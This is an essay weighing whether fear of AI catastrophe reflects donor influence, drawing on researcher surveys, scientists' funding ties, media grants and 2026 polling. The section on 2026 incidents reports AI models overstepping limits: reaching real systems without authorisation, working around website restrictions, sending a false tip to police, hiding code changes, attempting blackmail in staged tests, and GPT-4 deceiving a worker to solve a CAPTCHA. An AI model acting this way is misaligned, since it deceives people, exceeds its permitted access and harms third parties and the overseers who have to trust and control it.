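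The standard AI textbook raised the subject too. The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, appeared in 1995, five years before Yudkowsky founded his institute, and ended by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. The third edition, in 2009, listed the end of the human race among the possible consequences. By then the book also referred readers to Yudkowsky, so the later editions are weaker evidence that the concern arose independently.

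These early warnings also support the critics' case. Good's argument was in print for 35 years before anyone founded an institute to work on it, and thousands of students must have read Russell and Norvig's question without changing their plans. The argument alone can't explain why people took it up after ignoring it for so long. Critics attribute the change to organisers and donors. The other obvious explanation is progress in AI, since no machine in 1965 was capable enough to worry even someone who accepted everything Good wrote.

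### What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys are a better guide to what ordinary AI researchers think than a few famous names, which anyone can pick to suit their case. One of the earliest surveys to cover catastrophe came from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 people replied. Two of Bostrom's colleagues, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, helped to word the questions. People who had attended conferences on AGI put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe at 24% on average. Among the 100 most-cited AI authors, the average was 8%, though only 29 of them answered. Groups closer to the movement seem to have worried more, as critics would predict.

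The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, whatever their views. Each respondent divides 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Survey | Researchers invited | Replies | Median chance of "extremely good" | Median chance of "extremely bad" |
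|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 20% | 5% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | 10% | 5% |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2023 figures from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both surveys, while the median for an extremely good outcome halved. Over roughly the same period, spending on AI safety grew more than tenfold and ChatGPT came out. If donors were trying to frighten AI researchers, there is no sign in the median that they succeeded. But 5% is also a round number for "unlikely but possible", and people may choose it without much thought.

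Respondents disagreed widely, which the median does not show. In 2022, AI Impacts found that a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more in 2023, depending on the wording of the question. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

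Supporters sometimes overstate what these numbers show. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% figure soon after claiming a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. The other 62% of respondents to that question gave less than a 10% chance. The survey supports the weaker claim that a large minority of AI researchers think the danger is substantial and many of the rest don't rule it out.

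There is more agreement about research. In the 2016 survey, 47% wanted society to give AI safety higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68% in a separate survey from 2019. In the most recent survey in Grace's series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2024), the figure was 72%, so most of the rise came before ChatGPT. The 2019 survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so someone who only wanted self-driving cars to crash less could have agreed.

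### Did worried people answer more often?

About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 didn't reply. If most of them were unconcerned, the true median could be well below 5%. Grace discusses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents could earn $50, so people with no interest in extinction had a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit because of the questions. In 2022 she sent some invitations with the logo of Yudkowsky's institute and some without it, and response rates hardly differed.

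Grace's best evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents called those effects a particular interest. Activists who rushed to fill in the survey can't have produced the median, because removing them doesn't change it.

Firm sceptics may still have stayed away from the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", ignored the invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers. She also objected that the survey left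 out the main conferences on AI ethics.

A rough calculation partly addresses this difficulty. About 2,700 people answered the "extremely bad" question in 2023, and 38% of them, more than 1,000, gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Even if nobody who stayed silent was worried, and all of the roughly 290 people with a particular interest in superintelligence were among the worried, that would leave more than 700 published AI researchers who had no such interest but were still worried. They would be under 4% of those invited, which is far from a consensus but far too many people to be the circle around a few institutes.

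*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a clearly self-selected group, people who came to a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event started, their median estimate of the risk was about 50%. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%.

### How the wording changes the answers

Besides the five-way question, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question: one about future AI advances in general, one about the next hundred years, and one about human inability to control AI. The median answer was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third. These medians are inconsistent as forecasts, because a catastrophe from losing control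 of AI can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI of any kind.

The forecasts of AI progress are even less consistent. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, it reached 50% in 2116. A gap of almost 70 years shows that these forecasts are not precise.

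In another study, people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower. A 5% answer reduced by that much would be about 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that only one experiment has found this, and that someone who meant a tiny number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Grace also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. I think this is a fair defence of the claim that many researchers are worried, but I wouldn't use the percentages where accuracy matters.

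Critics also point to AI Impacts' funding, which came partly from Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist donors. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. Her first point is not very reassuring, since the money is easy to find largely because one movement likes such surveys. It matters more that she published the questions and that other people can ask different ones.

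In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London analysed a survey that 4,260 AI researchers answered in the summer of 2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% named misinformation. When asked to weigh benefits against risks, 87% thought the benefits were at least as great.

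The two results are compatible. Someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction in the long run and still worry most about fake videos before the next election. O'Donovan and colleagues show that AI risk is not most researchers' main worry, which Grace's surveys didn't measure. Their work usefully corrects newspaper headlines, but it doesn't show that most researchers think the danger is negligible.

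The London survey also has a lower response rate. The team reports 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. It analysed 4,260 replies from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%. The team has its own opinions, too, and describes AI safety research as giving priority to "speculative risks". A critic who distrusts Grace's survey because of her donors should also ask whether O'Donovan's team hoped to find that few researchers share those donors' fears.

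The results of other surveys depend heavily on their definitions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, a threshold far below human extinction.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Only about a fifth had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, and the least worried people tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. People in the movement may conclude that sceptics haven't read enough about the subject, while critics may conclude that the movement recruits people through this reading. The survey can't show which is right,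 because people who already found the danger plausible would also read more about it.

### Prominent supporters and sceptics

Famous people's estimates of AI risk are a poor substitute for surveys. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven estimates, from above 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, then at Meta. Several of the others belong to the movement or fund it, including Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and Vitalik Buterin, and Musk and Amodei run AI companies. Their estimates are weak evidence of what a disinterested expert would think.

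The table shows whether each of nine prominent scientists, six who endorse the concern and three who reject it, counts as an independent researcher, meaning one with no ties to the movement or to an AI company at the time.

| Researcher | Position | Main reason | Ties at the time | Later ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Worried, publicly by 2014 | A machine with the wrong goal will pursue it against our wishes | University post; unpaid adviser to the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute | Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to start his centre in 2016 |
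| Geoffrey Hinton, Toronto | Worried, May 2023 | Digital minds can share what they learn and may soon outthink us | Google since 2013; investor in the AI company Cohere | Left Google; advises an AI start-up |
| Yoshua Bengio, Montreal | Worried, spring 2023 | Human-level AI may be near, and nobody knows how to control it | University post; Open Philanthropy gave his institute $2.4 million in 2017 | Founded LawZero in 2025 with money from movement-linked donors |
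| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua | Worried, October 2023 | Companies are racing to build systems they can't reliably control | University post | Safety talks with Western scientists that FAR AI helped organise |
| Ya-Qin Zhang, Tsinghua | Worried, May 2023 | The danger grows as AI controls physical machines and biology | President of Baidu until 2019; runs an institute with industry partners | The same talks |
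| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Worried, May 2023 | We have given a superintelligence no reason to protect us | State research post; joint work with Cambridge researchers | United Nations advisory body on AI |
| Yann LeCun, New York University | Dismissive, by 2019 | Wanting to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence | Facebook, now Meta, since 2013 | Left in 2025 to start an AI company |
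| Emily Bender, Washington | Dismissive, by 2023 | Language models produce text without understanding it | University post; co-author of Gebru | Co-wrote *The AI Con* with a director at Gebru's institute |
| Arvind Narayanan, Princeton | Sceptical, by 2023 | AI will spread slowly, and nobody can estimate the odds of extinction | University post | Co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*; directs a technology policy centre |

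Of the Western scientists, Russell has the strongest claim to have taken up the concern independently. He began advising the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute at about the time he became outspoken, so a strict critic could count him as part of the movement. But he had already raised the question in his 1995 textbook, before either organisation existed. His large grant came two years after his public warnings, so it can't have caused them, though it allowed him to train students who share his concern.

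Hinton doesn't meet the definition, because he worked for Google. But it is hard to see how working there made him afraid of AI, since Google sold AI and he left so that he could speak freely about its dangers. He had also heard the arguments by 2015, when he told the New Yorker that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. At the time, he didn't expect machines to reach that level before 2070. By 2023 he thought they might get there much sooner, and his timeline seems to have changed more than his view of what would happen.

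Open Philanthropy paid Bengio's institute $2.4 million for safety research in 2017, so he doesn't count as an outsider under the definition. But he kept working on more capable AI for another six years, and began warning about the risk only after ChatGPT convinced him that human-level AI might be years rather than many decades away. That delay counts against the view that the money caused his concern. Bengio has also written about how hard it was to accept that his life's work might be dangerous, so he had a strong personal motive to keep believing that it wasn't.

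Gebru's explanation, that Max Tegmark persuaded Bengio to take up the concern, could still be partly true. Hinton and Bengio both knew people in the movement and had access to its books, as did nearly every AI researcher by 2023. The definition of an outsider can exclude people who took salaries or grants from the movement, but if it also excluded everyone who had heard of Bostrom's ideas, almost no one would be left to examine.

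The Chinese scientists come closest to a natural comparison, because they work in a country where effective altruism has little presence and few politicians answer to its donors. Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, meets the definition. Zeng, who told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, more or less meets it too. In 2021, the computer scientist Gao Wen and colleagues published a Chinese paper on the dangers of AGI, including machines that people could no longer control. But Bostrom's book had been available in Chinese since 2015, so their work doesn't prove that the idea arose separately.

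Western organisers were also involved in some of the Chinese endorsements. Zhang and Zeng signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which the Center for AI Safety wrote. Yao's clearest early endorsement was a paper he wrote with Bengio, Hinton, Russell and others, including Jan Brauner, a co-author of Grace's survey. A critic can reasonably say that the movement found these scientists and gave them something to sign, but an American donor's grants don't explain why Yao, a Turing Award winner in Beijing, agreed to put his name to it.

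Russell, Yao and Zeng therefore pass, two of them with small reservations. Zhang is a doubtful case because of his business career, and Hinton and Bengio fail. I think this is enough to reject the strong claim that only the movement's money or a company's interest makes scientists afraid of AI. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that the movement's books, letters and meetings helped the concern spread.

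### Are the sceptics independent?

LeCun fails the same test as Hinton, with a stronger financial motive. Meta paid him for 12 years, and his new company would suffer if governments restricted advanced AI. His argument still deserves a hearing. He thinks people fear superintelligence because they imagine it with human instincts. Humans compete for status because their ancestors lived in groups where status brought food and mates, and a machine has no such ancestors. Russell answers that a machine could resist being switched off without any such instinct, because it can't carry out an instruction, such as fetching the coffee, once it is off.

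Bender and Narayanan have no comparable company tie. Both have written books against AI hype, and Russell has written one about the danger, so all three gain something when people agree with them. Bender sees talk of extinction as advertising for language models, and she denies that they understand anything. Her denial is a stronger objection to claims about consciousness than to claims about danger, since a program could break into a bank's computers without understanding money the way people do.

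Narayanan makes the more careful argument. He and his colleague Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, which took decades to change factories even after it worked well. They argue that organisations adopt risky tools slowly, so people will have time to add safeguards. Narayanan also argues that estimates of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because nobody has past cases to count or a tested theory to calculate from. The inconsistent answers in Grace's surveys support him on this. Events could more easily disprove his forecast about speed. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but companies have since announced that it is arriving.

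Both sides include independent researchers. A critic who discounts Hinton because of his ties to Google must also discount LeCun because of his ties to Meta. That still leaves Russell and Yao, who share the concern about AI risk, and Bender and Narayanan, who dispute it.

### What people could observe in 2015, 2023 and 2026

By January 2015, researchers had seen AI become much better at recognising images, and DeepMind had built a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. No system could plan a week's work, let alone resist its operators. People who took superintelligence seriously then did so because of arguments, and recent progress gave them reason to think those arguments might matter soon. Critics who say that evidence of danger played little part are nearly right about 2015.

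By the spring of 2023, GPT-4 could write programs and pass professional exams. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on it, had threatened users. In a test before its release, GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines, and claimed to be a person with poor eyesight so that the worker would help. The testers had set it up to seek such help, and they came from a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with close ties to the movement. A critic could therefore say that the movement was now producing its own evidence. But anyone could use the model, and its abilities were what alarmed Hinton and Bengio.

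More recent evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. That mistake explains how the models could reach those systems, but it doesn't make their conduct reassuring.

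Anthropic published a broader report on 9 October. During tests and internal use, its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the company's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

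Company interest is a weak explanation for such a report. Anthropic was telling customers, regulators and a police department that it couldn't fully control its product, in the month it filed to sell shares, even if the report might also make Claude sound powerful. The police had the false tip on their own system, so the evidence for at least that incident didn't depend on the company's word.

Anthropic's researchers have also reported milder cases, in which agents altered records, hid a code change or coached a person they were supposed to obey. The company says it has made substantial progress against an earlier problem, in which models tried to blackmail people in staged scenarios. A review described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, to reach outside resources.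 Models did make use of sandboxes that people had set up badly.

Opinion has shifted with the evidence, at least among people close to the technology. In September 2026 Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of AI at about 50% in his Time magazine article *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Neither man counts as independent, so a November survey of AI researchers is more useful here. More than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic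 risk*. That is a much stronger position than wanting more safety research, though people can want a slowdown because of jobs or misuse as well as extinction.

The incidents of 2026 support some of the old arguments better than others. They include clear examples of what Wiener worried about, a machine pursuing its task in ways its makers didn't want, and people can recognize these examples without trusting a donor or a philosopher. But an agent that gets around a website's restriction to finish a job is not trying to take power from anyone. The evidence so far has not refuted Thorstad's objection that power may be useful to a machine without the machine pursuing it regardless of the consequences.

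## Did donors create public worry about AI?

Unlike AI researchers, most voters can't judge the incidents of 2026 for themselves and have to rely on what they read and watch, so it is fair to ask who pays for it. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, claimed in a November 2025 post on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Sacks put this "propaganda money" at more than $1 billion, a figure he took from Nirit Weiss-Blatt. As evidence that it had worked, he cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

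If Sacks is right, the donors' spending must have reached ordinary people before their worry grew, and people in countries without such donors should be less worried. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". He said people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs.

In September 2026, just after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in AI development, the accusation became a government campaign. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) also quotes Trump telling Nvidia's chief executive that "the whole thing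 is a hoax". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. Sacks's post had explained where the distrust came from, but Trump went further and said that there was nothing to fear.

### Fellowships and paid videos

Donors aimed most of their money at elite institutions rather than the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a decade in which they spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging those institutions to take AI risk seriously. Paying for popular videos is a recent change of strategy.

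Donors' main channel into newsrooms is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Its one-year fellowship combines three months of training with nine months at a news organisation, and Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review among past hosts. In Manifund's database of AI safety grants, the entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records $26 million from 11 funders since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving. The centre plans to spend $10 million by the end of 2027, starting with $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR, and another $250,000 for NPR (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

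In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported on accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute. According to a Semafor article that Roush (2025) quotes, OpenAI complained to NBC that the institute helped to fund Tarbell, and NBC quietly added a disclosure to the story. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, answered that the centre keeps "strict editorial independence from all funders and donors". The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* adds that the centre says it doesn't select fellows for their ideology. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls the whole enterprise a fear factory, but acknowledges the centre's assurances that independent judges score applications and that its staff never see a story before publication.

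The Future of Life Institute had given Tarbell $150,000, less than 1% of the centre's money, which was too little to let it dictate coverage. But NBC should have told its readers about the connection before OpenAI complained. Tarbell's rules also still let donors influence how much coverage a subject gets, because paying for extra reporters on it will produce more stories about it, even if the donors edit none of them. Some of those stories will have little to do with extinction, like the one at NBC, which was about how a company treated its critics.

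The donors have been more open about wanting to persuade people when they fund online video. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since it launched an accelerator for them in 2025, and it plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required participating creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's impact on society, a topic that could include automation at work as well as catastrophe.

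Paying creators clearly helps a message reach more people. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million from a single paid collaboration. It also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that got 1.8 million views. It is less clear that the payments change what people believe. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views, and that he himself leaned toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

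These sums are small compared with Sacks's $1 billion. Two years of the institute's planned spending would come to $2.4 million, and adding everything Tarbell has ever received brings the total to about $28 million, less than 3% of that amount. Donors have also paid for other publicity, including ControlAI's sponsorships, but the total would have to be many times higher for "propaganda money" to fairly describe the whole billion.

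### When worry rose

Single polls are a poor guide to whether people became more worried. In March 2026, an NBC News survey of registered voters found that only 26% viewed AI favourably (The Washington Times, 2026). Four months later, the polling firm HarrisX put the figure at 56% (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in four months, so the difference probably comes from the questions or the samples. Our World in Data warns that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare.

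Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) provides one of the few such series. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Distrust fell between 2023 and 2025, while donors' spending on AI safety was growing. In 2025, when the share was 31%, Sacks accused donors of manufacturing distrust.

The rise after 2025 fits his theory better, because donors began paying for videos on a larger scale then. It was also steepest among adults under 30, who watch a lot of online video. In that group, the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 36% to 47% in a year. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read headlines about extinction became slightly more worried about AI, which suggests that such an effect is possible. But over the same year, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from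 62% to 75%, and people looking for their first job have reasons to dislike AI that didn't come from videos that donors paid for.

Product releases don't match the polls neatly either. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out shortly before or during the year of the first high figure, but attitudes then improved for two years while the models became much more capable. Everyday use may matter more. In an older YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. Using AI may make people warier of it, but frequent users probably also read and watch more about it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of publicity.

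People worry most about harms that donors have not concentrated on, which weakens the claim that donors manufactured public distrust of AI. In a March 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race (*Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). The Seismic Foundation, which promotes AI safety and presumably hoped for a different result, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders (2026) that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

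Fear of extinction has also grown among liberals but not conservatives. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A campaign that had fooled the whole country would have made conservatives more worried too. Liberals may be reacting to the Trump administration's support for AI companies, although the poll doesn't test this. Or the videos may mostly reach liberals.

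### The polls of September 2026

Many people now say they are worried about extinction when pollsters ask about it directly. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. That includes 17% who called this outcome "almost certain", 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Trump's. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also reports that about half of respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

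Forlini cites this poll as a sign that hostility to AI grew after the administration began attacking effective altruism. The poll can't show that on its own, because the polling company interviewed its 2,064 respondents between 13 and 15 September, just as the attacks were starting and only days after Amodei's call for a slowdown and a researcher's angry resignation from Anthropic. A YouGov survey from 18 to 21 September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), is better evidence, at least judging by its headline.

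Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gives mixed evidence. It found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. And 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

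Worry about catastrophe probably grew during the campaign against effective altruism, but warnings from inside the AI companies are a more likely cause than the campaign's attacks. Those warnings were front-page news, and no donor had to pay for the coverage. The attacks don't seem to have reassured many people. In an Associated Press poll published in October, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

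### Countries with fewer such donors

Sacks's figures for China and the United States match an Ipsos survey in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. The same survey found that 80% of Indonesians and 77% of Thais saw more benefit than harm in AI products. Effective altruist donors have spent little in either country, so these results fit his theory just as well as the Chinese result does.

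Canada and the Netherlands don't fit this explanation. They surely receive far less of this money, yet the figure was 40% in Canada, about the same as in the United States, and 36% in the Netherlands. The American figure had also risen by four points since 2022, although it should have fallen if propaganda was working. A simpler pattern is that people in rich Western countries are more suspicious of AI than people in fast-growing Asian ones. The Chinese result also needs some caution, because Ipsos's sample there is more urban and better educated than the population, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

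Britain is less useful as a comparison because ControlAI and other groups that warn of catastrophe are based there. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that concern was also rising in Britain in September 2026.

### Money on the other side

The symmetry test is to check whether Sacks's reasoning would also discredit his own side. AI companies and their investors also pay for influence over newsrooms and audiences.

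| Who pays | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn and others | Tarbell's fellowships and grants | $26 million since 2022 |
| Future of Life Institute | Videos and other media on AI safety | $100,000 a month (planned) |
| OpenAI | Fellowships that help local newsrooms use AI | $10 million more in 2026, half of it in product credits |
| Build American AI, an arm of Leading the Future | Campaign for a single national AI policy | $10 million |

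Build American AI uses much the same method as the groups it opposes. A marketing agency working for it offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's AI progress as a threat, according to a Wired article that Pixel Envy quotes. An agency employee said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. Tarbell has drawn complaints, but it publishes the names of its fellows' hosts and tells readers which stories it paid for.

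OpenAI's gift, which Abu-Fadel (2026) describes in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, is harder to compare. It goes to the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news, and funds newsrooms' use of AI, not their reporting on it. In an earlier round, for instance, The Seattle Times planned to use AI to help sell advertisements, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024). Still, an editor whose newspaper depends on OpenAI's money and software has a reason to cover the company less critically.

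Americans became more worried about AI in 2026 despite the industry's spending, which suggests that spending on this scale does not easily make the public more enthusiastic. One reason may be that Leading the Future spends much of its money on elections, where it needs to win over candidates rather than the whole public.

Seth Baum, who directs a research institute on global catastrophes, expected a fight of this kind eight years earlier. His paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) drew on the history of companies promoting doubt about the dangers of tobacco, industrial chemicals and global warming to avoid regulation. Baum thought most scepticism about superintelligence was still honest intellectual debate. But he argued that AI companies could develop a strong profit motive to encourage such scepticism, and that a campaign to do so would probably succeed because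 the subject is so uncertain and there are plenty of real sceptics to quote.

Baum was right that scepticism would become political. His forecast that it would succeed looks doubtful if success means persuading the public, since most Americans now say the danger is real. But tobacco companies gained a great deal by delaying laws, which didn't require convincing everyone that smoking was safe, and AI companies could do the same even if most of the public disagrees with them. Baum also works on catastrophic risks for a living, so Sacks could say that he has an interest in discrediting sceptics.

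### Why opponents give similar explanations

Left-wing critics and accelerationists could name nearly the same donors. Both describe a small, rich network with a strange ideology that has spread fear of imaginary machines. But Timnit Gebru wants companies to answer for the harm they do now and researchers to stop pursuing AGI, while Sacks wants fewer rules so that the United States can stay ahead of China.

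Gebru and accelerationists can explain the fear of extinction in the same way and still disagree about policy, because the origin of a fear doesn't determine what anyone should do about AI. Gebru thinks AI companies already exploit workers and discriminate, and that legislators would have more time to deal with these problems if they stopped discussing extinction. Accelerationists think AI will mostly do good and that people will die if it is delayed, so they hope there would be little reason to regulate it without the fear of extinction.

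The two sides do disagree about public distrust of AI. Sacks says it is artificial, whereas critics on the left think people who live beside data centres or work under surveillance software have good reasons for it. The two sides also attribute opposite effects to the donors. Critics on the left usually complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, while Sacks believes it turns them against AI in general. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of distraction in their experiments, which slightly favours Sacks on this point.

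Some critics blame money on both sides. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of pushing stories about extinction. The center also funds coverage it thinks the public needs, offering reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's present effects. Merve Hickok, whose nonprofit campaigns for fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the flood of money into the opposing camps had polarised the field just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

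Voters are less divided than the people trying to influence them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Such standards could apply to biased hiring programs as well as to superintelligence.
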